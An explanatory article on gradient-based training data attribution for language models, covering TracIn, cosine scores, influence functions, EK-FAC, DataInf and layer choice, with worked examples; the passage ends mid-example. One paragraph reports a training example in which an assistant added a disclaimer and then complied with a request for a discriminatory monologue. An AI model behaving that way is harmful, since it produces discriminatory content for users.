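# Gradient-based retrieval of influential training examples and the choice of network layers

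## The task of finding the training examples behind a prediction

Training data attribution means estimating how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the model does. For example, if a language model gives the wrong date for a treaty, an engineer might want a list of the training examples ranked by how much they contributed to that answer. The input and output being investigated together form the *test example*, and each training example to be scored is a *candidate*.

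*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, describes an attribution method as a function. It takes the training examples, one or more test examples and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and returns one score per training example. According to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the size of the score gives the strength of the influence, and its sign shows whether the training example reinforces the model's behaviour or works against it.

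Gradient-based methods compute the score from derivatives of the model's error. For a large model, these derivatives take up so much space that most methods either use only some of the network's layers or compress the derivatives from all of them. This choice affects how much computation and storage the method needs and which training examples rank highest.

### The experiment behind the ranking

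Training examples can also be ranked with BM25, a standard text-search score based on shared words, which is fast and needs no access to the model. But a document can share many words with an output without having contributed to it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes this distinction, treating causal influence rather than surface overlap as the target of attribution.

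The standard causal question is how a model's predictions would change if one training point had been absent. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) posed this question and brought this line of work into deep learning. Leave-one-out retraining answers the question by removing the example, training again on the rest, and comparing the two models on the test example.

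The comparison needs a number, and the usual one is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicted something. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For a whole document of $T$ tokens, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, take the average:

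$$L(d;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters that come out of training without candidate $z$, the leave-one-out effect is

$$L(\text{test example};\theta_{-z}) - L(\text{test example};\theta)$$

A positive value means that removing the candidate raised the loss, so the candidate had been helping. Similarly, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) says that removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

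This experiment is practical on a small enough model. Koh and Liang ran it on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images that their method scored as most influential for one test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones.

Leave-one-out retraining is much harder to do for language models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), a method for large-scale attribution, measured the effect of removing single training examples from GPT2-small, a model of 124 million parameters that is tiny by current standards. The training set was cut to 1,024 text sequences, and 50 of them were chosen for removal, one at a time. Because training is partly random, retrained models can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing example, so the results were averaged over 50 random seeds. Each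 seed required one model trained on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The same paper scores 3.8 million fine-tuning examples against a model of 70 billion parameters, where leave-one-out retraining would take 3.8 million fine-tuning runs even without repeats to average out the noise. When researchers retrain a language model as a check, they tend to remove examples in groups and look at very few outputs. *Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* did this for four test samples, removing the top 20, 50 or 100 candidates together.

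Apart from the computation it requires, removing one example at a time can also miss influential examples. Yu and colleagues note that dozens of differently worded articles may state the same fact. If only one of them is removed, the model may well still reproduce the fact, even though it learned the fact from the articles together.

"Remove and retrain" is only one of several counterfactuals that an influence score could estimate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a definition of influence has to specify which behaviour to measure, what to do to the training example (remove it or give it a little more weight), and how the model then responds (full retraining or a single update). They tested this on a small image classifier for which they could compute the answers accurately. Changing any one of the three choices could change the ranking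 of training examples. A single update and a full re-optimisation after a tiny change in weight gave almost unrelated rankings. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they may be estimating different things.

### What people want the scores for

Some users want to explain a model's prediction on a single test example. They will read perhaps the top ten training examples retrieved, and they need those ten to be real contributors. An influential training example may look nothing like the test example. *LoRIF* describes such a case in a 7-billion-parameter model. One training example contained a request for a discriminatory monologue presented as fiction, and an assistant reply that added a disclaimer and then complied. Two gradient methods ranked this example first for many sensitive but quite different prompts, including a legal negligence scenario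 and a piece on the effects of verbal abuse. A search by similarity of the model's internal representations returned examples on the same topic as each prompt, but these had much less measured effect on the model. The paper suggests that the model had learned to disclaim and then comply. That is plausible, but the researchers specifically looked for cases where the methods disagreed in this way, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

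Other users want to find mislabelled or harmful training data. They often start from examples they trust and search the harmful end of the ranking for candidates that make the model worse on them. They need a longer stretch of the list to be right, since they may delete a tenth of the data based on it. The score also has to detect the particular fault they care about. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations, then compared different scores using the same model and data. Scores computed from the model's output on the answer token found the wrong answers with an average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Scores computed from the loss on the explanation text reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched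 explanations, where one method reached 0.596 with it and 0.242 with an answer-based score.

In data selection, the goal is to choose training data for a target task rather than to explain a single prediction. The user scores a huge pool of candidates against a sample of the task and keeps thousands of them to train on. Jiao and colleagues, for example, score instruction data against samples from a mathematics benchmark. With a pool this large, the compute needed to score each candidate matters a great deal. Variety matters too, because a thousand near-copies of the best example would make a poor training set. For pre-training data, Jiao and colleagues use a partly random selection rule to keep the set diverse. They tested methods on data selection, filtering toxic or biased data, and tracing facts to their sources, and no method was best at all three.

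Since nobody can check a large model's scores against leave-one-out retraining directly, researchers rely on substitutes:

- They train models on random subsets of the data and compare what those models do with what the scores predicted; the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the two, still takes hundreds of training runs according to Jiao and colleagues.
- They plant examples whose effect they know, as Yu and colleagues do by fine-tuning on invented facts that the model cannot have met anywhere else.
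- They take a training example, paraphrase it, and see whether the scores rank the original first.
- They train a model on the highest-ranked data and measure how well it does on the target task.

### Loss gradients and training steps

Gradient-based methods avoid retraining by using the gradient of the loss, which also drives training. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on one example.

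Each training step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. Developers usually train language models with an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient before applying it, so the actual step differs somewhat from the raw gradient. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, and the last checkpoint is normally the finished model.

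Gradients are useful for attribution because, as Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) state in *Select or Project?*, an example's loss gradient encodes how a training step on that example would change the parameters. If a candidate's gradient points in a similar direction to the test example's gradient, a small step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the test example, so the candidate gets a high score. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the step would raise that loss.

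Comparing gradients at the last checkpoint takes less computation than leave-one-out retraining, but it answers a different question. Those gradients describe steps the finished model could take, while leave-one-out retraining concerns the steps the model took earlier, many of them when its parameters had quite different values. Some methods narrow this gap by repeating the comparison at several saved checkpoints. Influence functions narrow it by correcting for the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

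### Where the parameters are

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, stores its parameters in a stack of matrices. A *layer* is all the weights at one depth of the network, and a *component* is one matrix within a layer. AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT, the model that Hinterleitner and colleagues studied, is a conveniently small example, with 1.2 billion parameters in 16 layers.

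Text enters through the embedding layer, a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In this model, the matrix has 103 million parameters. Each token's vector then passes through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. The vector at any point along the way is usually called the hidden state.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text using four matrices of 4.2 million parameters each. Three of them, the query, key and value projections, each turn a token's hidden state into a new vector. The match between one token's query vector and another token's key vector determines how much of the other token's value vector goes into a mixture for the first token. The fourth matrix, the output projection, converts this mixture into a vector that the layer adds to the first token's hidden state.

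The other part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Its gate and up projections each turn the hidden state into a longer vector. The network passes the gate projection's output through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up projection's output, so the gate scales each entry. The down projection then shrinks the product back to the original length. Each of these three matrices has 16.8 million parameters, four times as many as each attention matrix.

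The output layer follows the top layer and turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is different from the attention output projection, which is inside every layer. Some models reuse the input embedding matrix as their output layer. Hinterleitner and colleagues count 113 matrices in all, seven in each of the 16 layers plus the input embedding, with no separate output matrix.

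Fine-tuning often adds one more set of parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapter is the product of an $m \times r$ matrix and an $r \times n$ matrix, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 32,768. This makes LoRA attractive for attribution, because a method that uses only the adapters' gradients has far shorter vectors to process. Yu and colleagues used LoRA to teach their invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter model.

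Full gradients take up a lot of disk space. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, one per-example gradient takes about 4.7 GB, or roughly four bytes per parameter. Hinterleitner and colleagues used only 988 training examples, but storing all the gradients would have taken about 4.6 terabytes. At the same four bytes per number, the 3.8 million examples and 70-billion-parameter model in *LoRIF* would need around an exabyte, which is a million terabytes. Recomputing the gradients on demand saves disk space but requires another pass through the training data for every new batch of test examples.

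The survey by Deng and colleagues lists several ways to shorten the gradient. Some methods keep only the part for the last layer, the MLP matrices or the LoRA adapters. Others use a random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. The survey also cites earlier evidence that scores from a single layer may not capture an example's full influence. Hinterleitner and colleagues complain that researchers have often picked the subset of parameters ad hoc, with little systematic testing.

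## Three ways to turn gradients into a score

Whichever layers a method keeps, it has to turn two gradients into one number. The three main ways are the dot product, the cosine and the influence function, and they can put different candidates first even when the gradients are the same. A model with only two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose the test example's gradient is (1, 1) and three candidates have these gradients:

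- a = (4, 0)
- b = (1, 1)
- c = (0, 2)

### The dot product and TracIn

Write $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on candidate $z$, $g_{\text{test}}$ for the test example's gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent on the candidate moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta g_z$. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new test loss:

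$$L(\text{test};\theta') \approx L(\text{test};\theta) + g_{\text{test}}\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

Putting in the step and rearranging gives

$$L(\text{test};\theta) - L(\text{test};\theta') \approx \eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_z$$

The drop in test loss is roughly the learning rate times the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The dot products for a, b and c are 4, 2 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on candidate a would lower the test loss by about 0.04, twice as much as a step on b or c, so a ranks first.

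The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) checked how much this matters on a 240,000-parameter network for handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in test loss at individual training steps had a correlation of 0.978, so the approximation was good for that network.

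Their method, TracIn, extends the calculation from one step to all of training. In its ideal form, it adds up how much the test loss fell at each step that used a given candidate. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over training. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that training on one example at a time is unrealistically slow. With a batch, the first-order version gives each example its own dot product divided by the batch size, since the batch gradient is the average of the per-example gradients.

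This would still mean replaying every training step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,\text{test}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\; g_z(\theta_i)\cdot g_{\text{test}}(\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before it. The formula assumes plain gradient descent that used each candidate once between checkpoints and kept the learning rate constant over that stretch. The derivation would have to change for an optimiser such as AdamW, although Garima and colleagues expected the practical formula to stay the same.

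The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Gradients shrink as the loss flattens out, so late checkpoints add little to the sum. In the digit network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 30th checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th for finding mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. Someone who has only the finished model can't recover what the earlier checkpoints show.

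Garima and colleagues also tested TracIn on finding wrong labels. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and scored each training image against itself, because a mislabelled image should be unusually important for its own wrong label. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top 20% of the TracIn ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. But both methods used only the last layer of the network, so this result doesn't show how they compare when they use every layer.

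### Large gradients and cosine similarity

The dot product mixes together two things, direction and length:

$$g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_z = \|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_z\|\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_z)$$

Ranking by dot product depends on the length of each candidate's gradient. The length of the test gradient has no effect on the ranking because it is the same for every candidate. Candidate b points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient and a is 45 degrees off, but a ranks higher because its gradient has length 4 and b's has length 1.41. A candidate with gradient (100, −95) would be almost at right angles to the test gradient, with a cosine of 0.03, but its dot product of 5 would put it ahead of all three. It would also rank near the top or bottom for most other test examples, because with a gradient that long even a tiny cosine gives a large positive or negative score.

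Examples that the model still gets wrong tend to have the longest gradients. With the usual loss, the derivative for each output score is the predicted probability of that answer, minus 1 if that answer is correct, so the derivatives are all close to zero when the model is confident and right. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training examples had strong scores, positive or negative, for many different test examples, and filtered these training examples out of their lists to get a clearer pattern.

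Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing by both lengths:

$$\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_z) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_z}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_z\|}$$

The scores are now 0.71 for a, 1 for b and 0.71 for c, so b comes first.

Cosine similarity discards the gradient's length, which is informative. A candidate with gradient (0.001, 0.001) also has a cosine of 1, although a training step on it would barely change the model. Koh and Liang note that in logistic regression, training points with high loss have more influence and outliers can dominate the parameters, so some of the repeatedly retrieved examples may be influential. Cosines also no longer estimate a change in loss, so adding them up over the training set doesn't give the total fall in test loss.

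Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared these scores on six classification datasets of images, text and tables. They wanted explanations of the form "the model thinks this is a cat because it saw this similar cat", and they set three minimum requirements:

- The ranking should change if a randomly initialised network replaces the trained one. If it stays the same, the score ignores what the model learned.
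- The top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the test example.
- The top-ranked example should also belong to the right subclass. For this test, the researchers randomly merged the original classes into two big ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test example.

They repeated each test ten times with 500 test examples. All the scores in the table below met the first requirement. The numbers are average success rates on the other two.

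| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function, normalised like a cosine | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

The gap between the normalised and unnormalised scores comes largely from gradient length. Hanawa and colleagues found that the training examples the dot product and the influence function ranked highest were almost always the few with extremely long gradients, whatever their class.

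These are good reasons to prefer the cosine for showing users a similar example, but they don't show that it finds the training examples that caused a prediction, because no one removed any examples and retrained. An influential example can belong to a different class from the test example. Koh and Liang describe an image network in which some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. The same-class test would count retrieving such an image as a failure.

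### The influence function

The influence function starts from leave-one-out retraining. Removing an example means reducing its weight in the training loss to zero, so Koh and Liang ask what happens when the weight changes by a tiny amount. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples, and suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. Now give candidate $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z;\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

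$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z;\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Call the shift in parameters $\Delta = \theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. The gradient of $R$ was zero at the old minimum, and moving by $\Delta$ changes it by about $H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Keeping only terms of first order in $\epsilon$ leaves

$$H\Delta + \epsilon g_z = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$$

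The test loss changes by $g_{\text{test}}\cdot\Delta$. Leaving out $-\epsilon$ gives a score that is positive when the candidate helps:

$$I(z,\text{test}) = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Removing the candidate corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted rise in test loss is $I/n$. Koh and Liang and some later papers keep the minus sign in their definitions, so a negative influence means the example is helpful.

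Suppose $H$ in the two-parameter model is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on a moves the parameters by $-\epsilon(1, 0)$, while the same weight on c moves them by $-\epsilon(0, 2)$. Candidate a's gradient is twice as long as c's but produces half the movement, because moving the first parameter raises the loss on the rest of the training data more steeply. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The final scores are 1, 1.25 and 2, and c ranks first.

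| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 0) | **4** | 0.71 | 1 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | **1** | 1.25 |
| c | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.71 | **2** |

The dot product estimates the effect of taking one more training step on the candidate. The influence function estimates what the parameters would be if the candidate had slightly more weight in the loss and training ran until the loss stopped falling.

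The inverse Hessian can also change a score's sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against an image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 seemed to help and every 1 seemed to hurt. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and only the labels decide the sign. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

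#### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The formula only works if $H$ has an inverse. If the loss is flat in some direction, there is no inverse, and if it is nearly flat, dividing by the tiny curvature produces enormous scores. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction and uses $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. This has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the current parameters.

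The size of $\lambda$ can affect the ranking. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the three scores become 0.94, 1.04 and 1.6, and c still leads. At $\lambda = 2$, a and c tie at 0.67, and above that a leads. As $\lambda$ grows, it outweighs the differences in curvature, and the ranking becomes that of the plain dot product. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature, which would be 0.25 in the example.

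A network that has not reached a minimum may also have directions of negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards. A small $\lambda$ does not fix this, so researchers usually replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J_i^\top H_{\hat y,i} J_i$$

$J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\hat y,i}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has another term, which comes from the curvature of the network itself. Dropping it amounts to treating the outputs as linear in the parameters near their current values. The usual language-model loss is convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues and $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any $\lambda > 0$.

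### Approximating the inverse in a large network

For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, $G$ has more than $10^{18}$ entries, so it is too large to store or invert directly. The product $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ is a single vector that doesn't depend on the candidate, so a method can compute it once per test example and then take its dot product with each candidate's gradient.

Koh and Liang estimated this vector with an iterative algorithm, now usually called LiSSA, which repeatedly multiplies by the curvature of small samples of training data. Grosse and colleagues say that it often needs thousands of iterations, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient, and it has to start again for every test example. They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead, and applied it to the MLP matrices of models with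 up to 52 billion parameters. It works like this:

1. Ignore any interaction between different weight matrices. This leaves one block of curvature for each matrix. An up projection with 16.8 million parameters, the size found in AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT, still has a block of about 280 trillion entries.
2. Replace each block with two much smaller matrices. At one position in the text, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors: the matrix's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. (An outer product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other.) EK-FAC treats these two vectors as statistically independent, so it only needs the average outer product of each one with itself. For the up projection, the two averages are matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 and 8,192 by 8,192.
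3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. Combined in pairs, they give a set of directions in which the approximate curvature acts separately, just as the curvature in the two-parameter example acts separately on each parameter.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions and use it as the curvature. The older K-FAC method multiplies the eigenvalues of the two small matrices instead, which is less accurate.
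5. For each test example, express its gradient in these directions, divide each coordinate by the curvature plus $\lambda$, and convert the result back.

The gradients for fitting the curvature come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, because the real next tokens would give a different matrix with worse properties. Fitting takes a lot of computation, and the result for the up projection takes 5.25 times as much space as the weights. But the fit is needed only once per model, and after that each new test example needs only some matrix multiplications. EK-FAC ignores interactions between weight matrices, so the score is a sum of one term per matrix.

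*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) tested how much accuracy these shortcuts lose, on networks small enough to allow comparison with the full Hessian. In every setting, a smaller error in the curvature went with a higher linear datamodeling score. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix scored about equally well. Treating layers separately lowered the scores somewhat, EK-FAC lowered them further, and K-FAC scored lowest. The gaps grew with network depth but not width. A better approximation than EK-FAC can therefore still improve accuracy, at least in small networks.

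#### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, offer a simpler method for models fine-tuned with LoRA. In each layer, they approximate the curvature by the average outer product of the training gradients with themselves, using the real labels. The inverse of this average is hard to compute, so they swap the order and average the inverses:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

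Each matrix on the right contains only one gradient, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives its inverse exactly:

$$\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\right)$$

Multiplying this by the test gradient requires only dot products between gradients, so DataInf avoids building a large matrix or running an iterative solver.

The two sides of the swap can differ a lot, though. Suppose the two-parameter model had four training examples, with gradients $(\sqrt8, 0)$, $(-\sqrt8, 0)$, $(0, \sqrt2)$ and $(0, -\sqrt2)$. They add up to zero, as gradients do at a minimum, and their average outer product is the same diagonal curvature as before, 4 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the exact inverse multiplies the two coordinates of the test gradient by 0.24 and 0.8. DataInf multiplies them by 2.06 and 2.22, which are almost equal. The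 scores are then 8.2, 4.3 and 4.4, so a ranks first again, as it did with the dot product. In general, DataInf scales a direction down strongly only if most of the training gradients lie close to it.

Real fine-tuning data gave better results than this artificial case. Kwon and colleagues computed the exact damped formula for RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with rank-1 adapters. On a dataset of paraphrases, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as the rank increased, which is consistent with their error bound, which grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. On another dataset, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, while LiSSA took 70 seconds and the exact formula took over three hours.

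They then fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of maths word problem and checked whether the top-ranked training examples were of the same type as the test problem. More than 99% were with DataInf, compared with 26% with the dot product. On sentence-editing tasks, the figures were 99.7% and 98.5%. Like the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, this one measures whether the retrieved examples look right, and a problem of the same type isn't necessarily the one that changed the answer.

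### What the scores mean for a deep network

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither is true of a language model. Koh and Liang tested their method on an image network that had not finished converging. With some damping, the predicted and actual effects of removing examples still had a correlation of 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

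Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) were much less optimistic in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They started with small networks trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. They could compute the Hessian exactly for these networks, so any error came from the influence function itself and not from approximating the Hessian. They compared the scores with the effect of removing each example and continuing training from the existing parameters.

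For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making networks deeper also reduced it considerably. Deeper networks had sharper curvature, and the parameter shift the formula predicted was further from the real one. These experiments used test examples with high loss, and Basu and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on which test example they chose.

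Basu and colleagues found that leave-one-out retraining, which is used to check influence scores, was itself noisy on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined both the scores and the validation procedures in these experiments because they thought the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

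#### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the comparison with retraining is the wrong test. They split the gap between influence functions and retraining into five sources of error. Most of it came from three of them, which arise because a deep network has no unique minimum and training stops before reaching one. They then worked out what the damped Gauss-Newton formula does predict. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters of the finished model, whether or not it has converged, and consider this objective:

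$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta_s) + \epsilon L(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, is zero when the model's outputs on training example $i$ match the finished model's, and it grows as they move apart. The last term keeps the parameters close to their original values. Together, the terms of the objective put a little extra weight on the candidate while changing the model's other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. The solution as a function of $\epsilon$ is called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Its rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$ is exactly $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$, which is the damped Gauss-Newton formula. This result requires neither convexity nor convergence. *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on this account to justify the same formula.

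This gives researchers something they can check on a real network. Grosse and colleagues compared several scores with the PBRF on small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. Both EK-FAC and LiSSA matched it better than the plain dot product, and EK-FAC was far faster than LiSSA when there were several test examples. In the language model, the training sequences EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the test example, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

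The reply justifies the formula, but for a narrower purpose than users wanted. An engineer who asks what the model would have said without a certain document is asking about retraining, and the PBRF describes only small changes to the existing model. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large changes during training, such as a reorganisation of the model's internal representations, and they did not test how well it captures the training effects people ultimately care about.

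#### Training as a random process

Retraining does not give a single result either, because the initial parameters and the order of the batches are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how a change in the dataset would shift the distribution of outputs over possible training runs. One approach is unrolled differentiation, which traces the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight through every training step to the final parameters. The paper shows that influence functions are a limit of this calculation, again without assuming a convex loss.

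On this view, influence functions are linked to many retraining runs taken together, so comparing a score with one retrained model, or a handful, can make it look worse than it is. The average over runs does not capture every effect, though, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues also find training examples that drastically change the distribution of a result without necessarily changing its mean.

A result about a limit does not guarantee accuracy for any particular model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argued that influence functions approximate the expected effect over training runs only under conditions too simple to hold in practice. Scores computed from a single run are also noisy. *f-INE* (2025) shuffled the order of the training data and found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method based on random projection) were inconsistent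 from one order to another. One example received a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Someone who deletes the lowest-scoring tenth of a dataset after a single run may therefore remove some examples because of where they fell in the shuffle.

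## How a score divides among layers, and what each layer costs

Each weight matrix accounts for one stretch of the full gradient, so the dot product of two gradients is the sum of the dot products for the separate matrices:

$$g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_z = \sum_{c} g_{\text{test},c}\cdot g_{z,c}$$

Here $c$ runs over the components, and $g_{z,c}$ is the part of the candidate's gradient that belongs to component $c$. *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward* (2021) uses the same identity for whole layers. Each term, multiplied by the learning rate, is roughly how much the test loss would fall if the training step on the candidate changed only that component.

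Because each term is a single number, a researcher can compute the terms once, store them and discard the gradients. The score for any set of components is then the sum of its stored terms. This makes it possible to rank the candidates using only the third layer, or everything except the value projections, without running the model again. Hinterleitner and colleagues stored the terms for the 113 components of AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT and used them to search for a good subset of components. They compared each of 988 test examples with five candidates, which required about 558,000 dot products for 4,940 pairs. At four bytes each, the results take up about 2 megabytes, whereas the gradients would need terabytes.

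### Cosine similarity across components

Cosines don't add up in this way. The dot products add, and so do the squared lengths, but the division has to come last. For a set $S$ of components,

$$\cos_S = \frac{\sum_{c\in S} g_{\text{test},c}\cdot g_{z,c}}{\sqrt{\sum_{c\in S}\|g_{\text{test},c}\|^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{c\in S}\|g_{z,c}\|^2}}$$

A method therefore also has to store each example's squared gradient length for every component, which takes little space. Components with long gradients can then dominate the combined cosine. Suppose the test example and the candidate both have gradients of length 1 in one component and length 10 in another, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1. The dot products are 0.9 and 10, and each example's squared lengths add up to 101. The cosine over both components is 10.9/101, or about 0.11, so the first component has hardly any effect even though the two gradients are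 closely aligned there. Averaging the two cosines would give 0.5, but that is a different score, which weights every component equally.

In real networks, gradient length can differ greatly between layers. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, measured the squared gradient length of each layer. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the output layer's value was 27.8 times the average for the layers inside the network. A cosine over the full gradient may therefore mostly reflect a few components.

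### Curvature that links layers

The influence function puts the inverse curvature between the two gradients, and curvature can link parameters in different layers. Written out by layer, the score is a double sum:

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_z = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} g_{\text{test},k}^\top \,(H^{-1})_{kl}\; g_{z,l}$$

A network with 16 layers has 256 of these terms, and only 16 of them involve a single layer.

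The two-parameter model from the previous section shows what the other terms do. Put each parameter in its own layer. The curvature was 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with nothing linking them, and candidates a, b and c scored 1, 1.25 and 2. Now add a link:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

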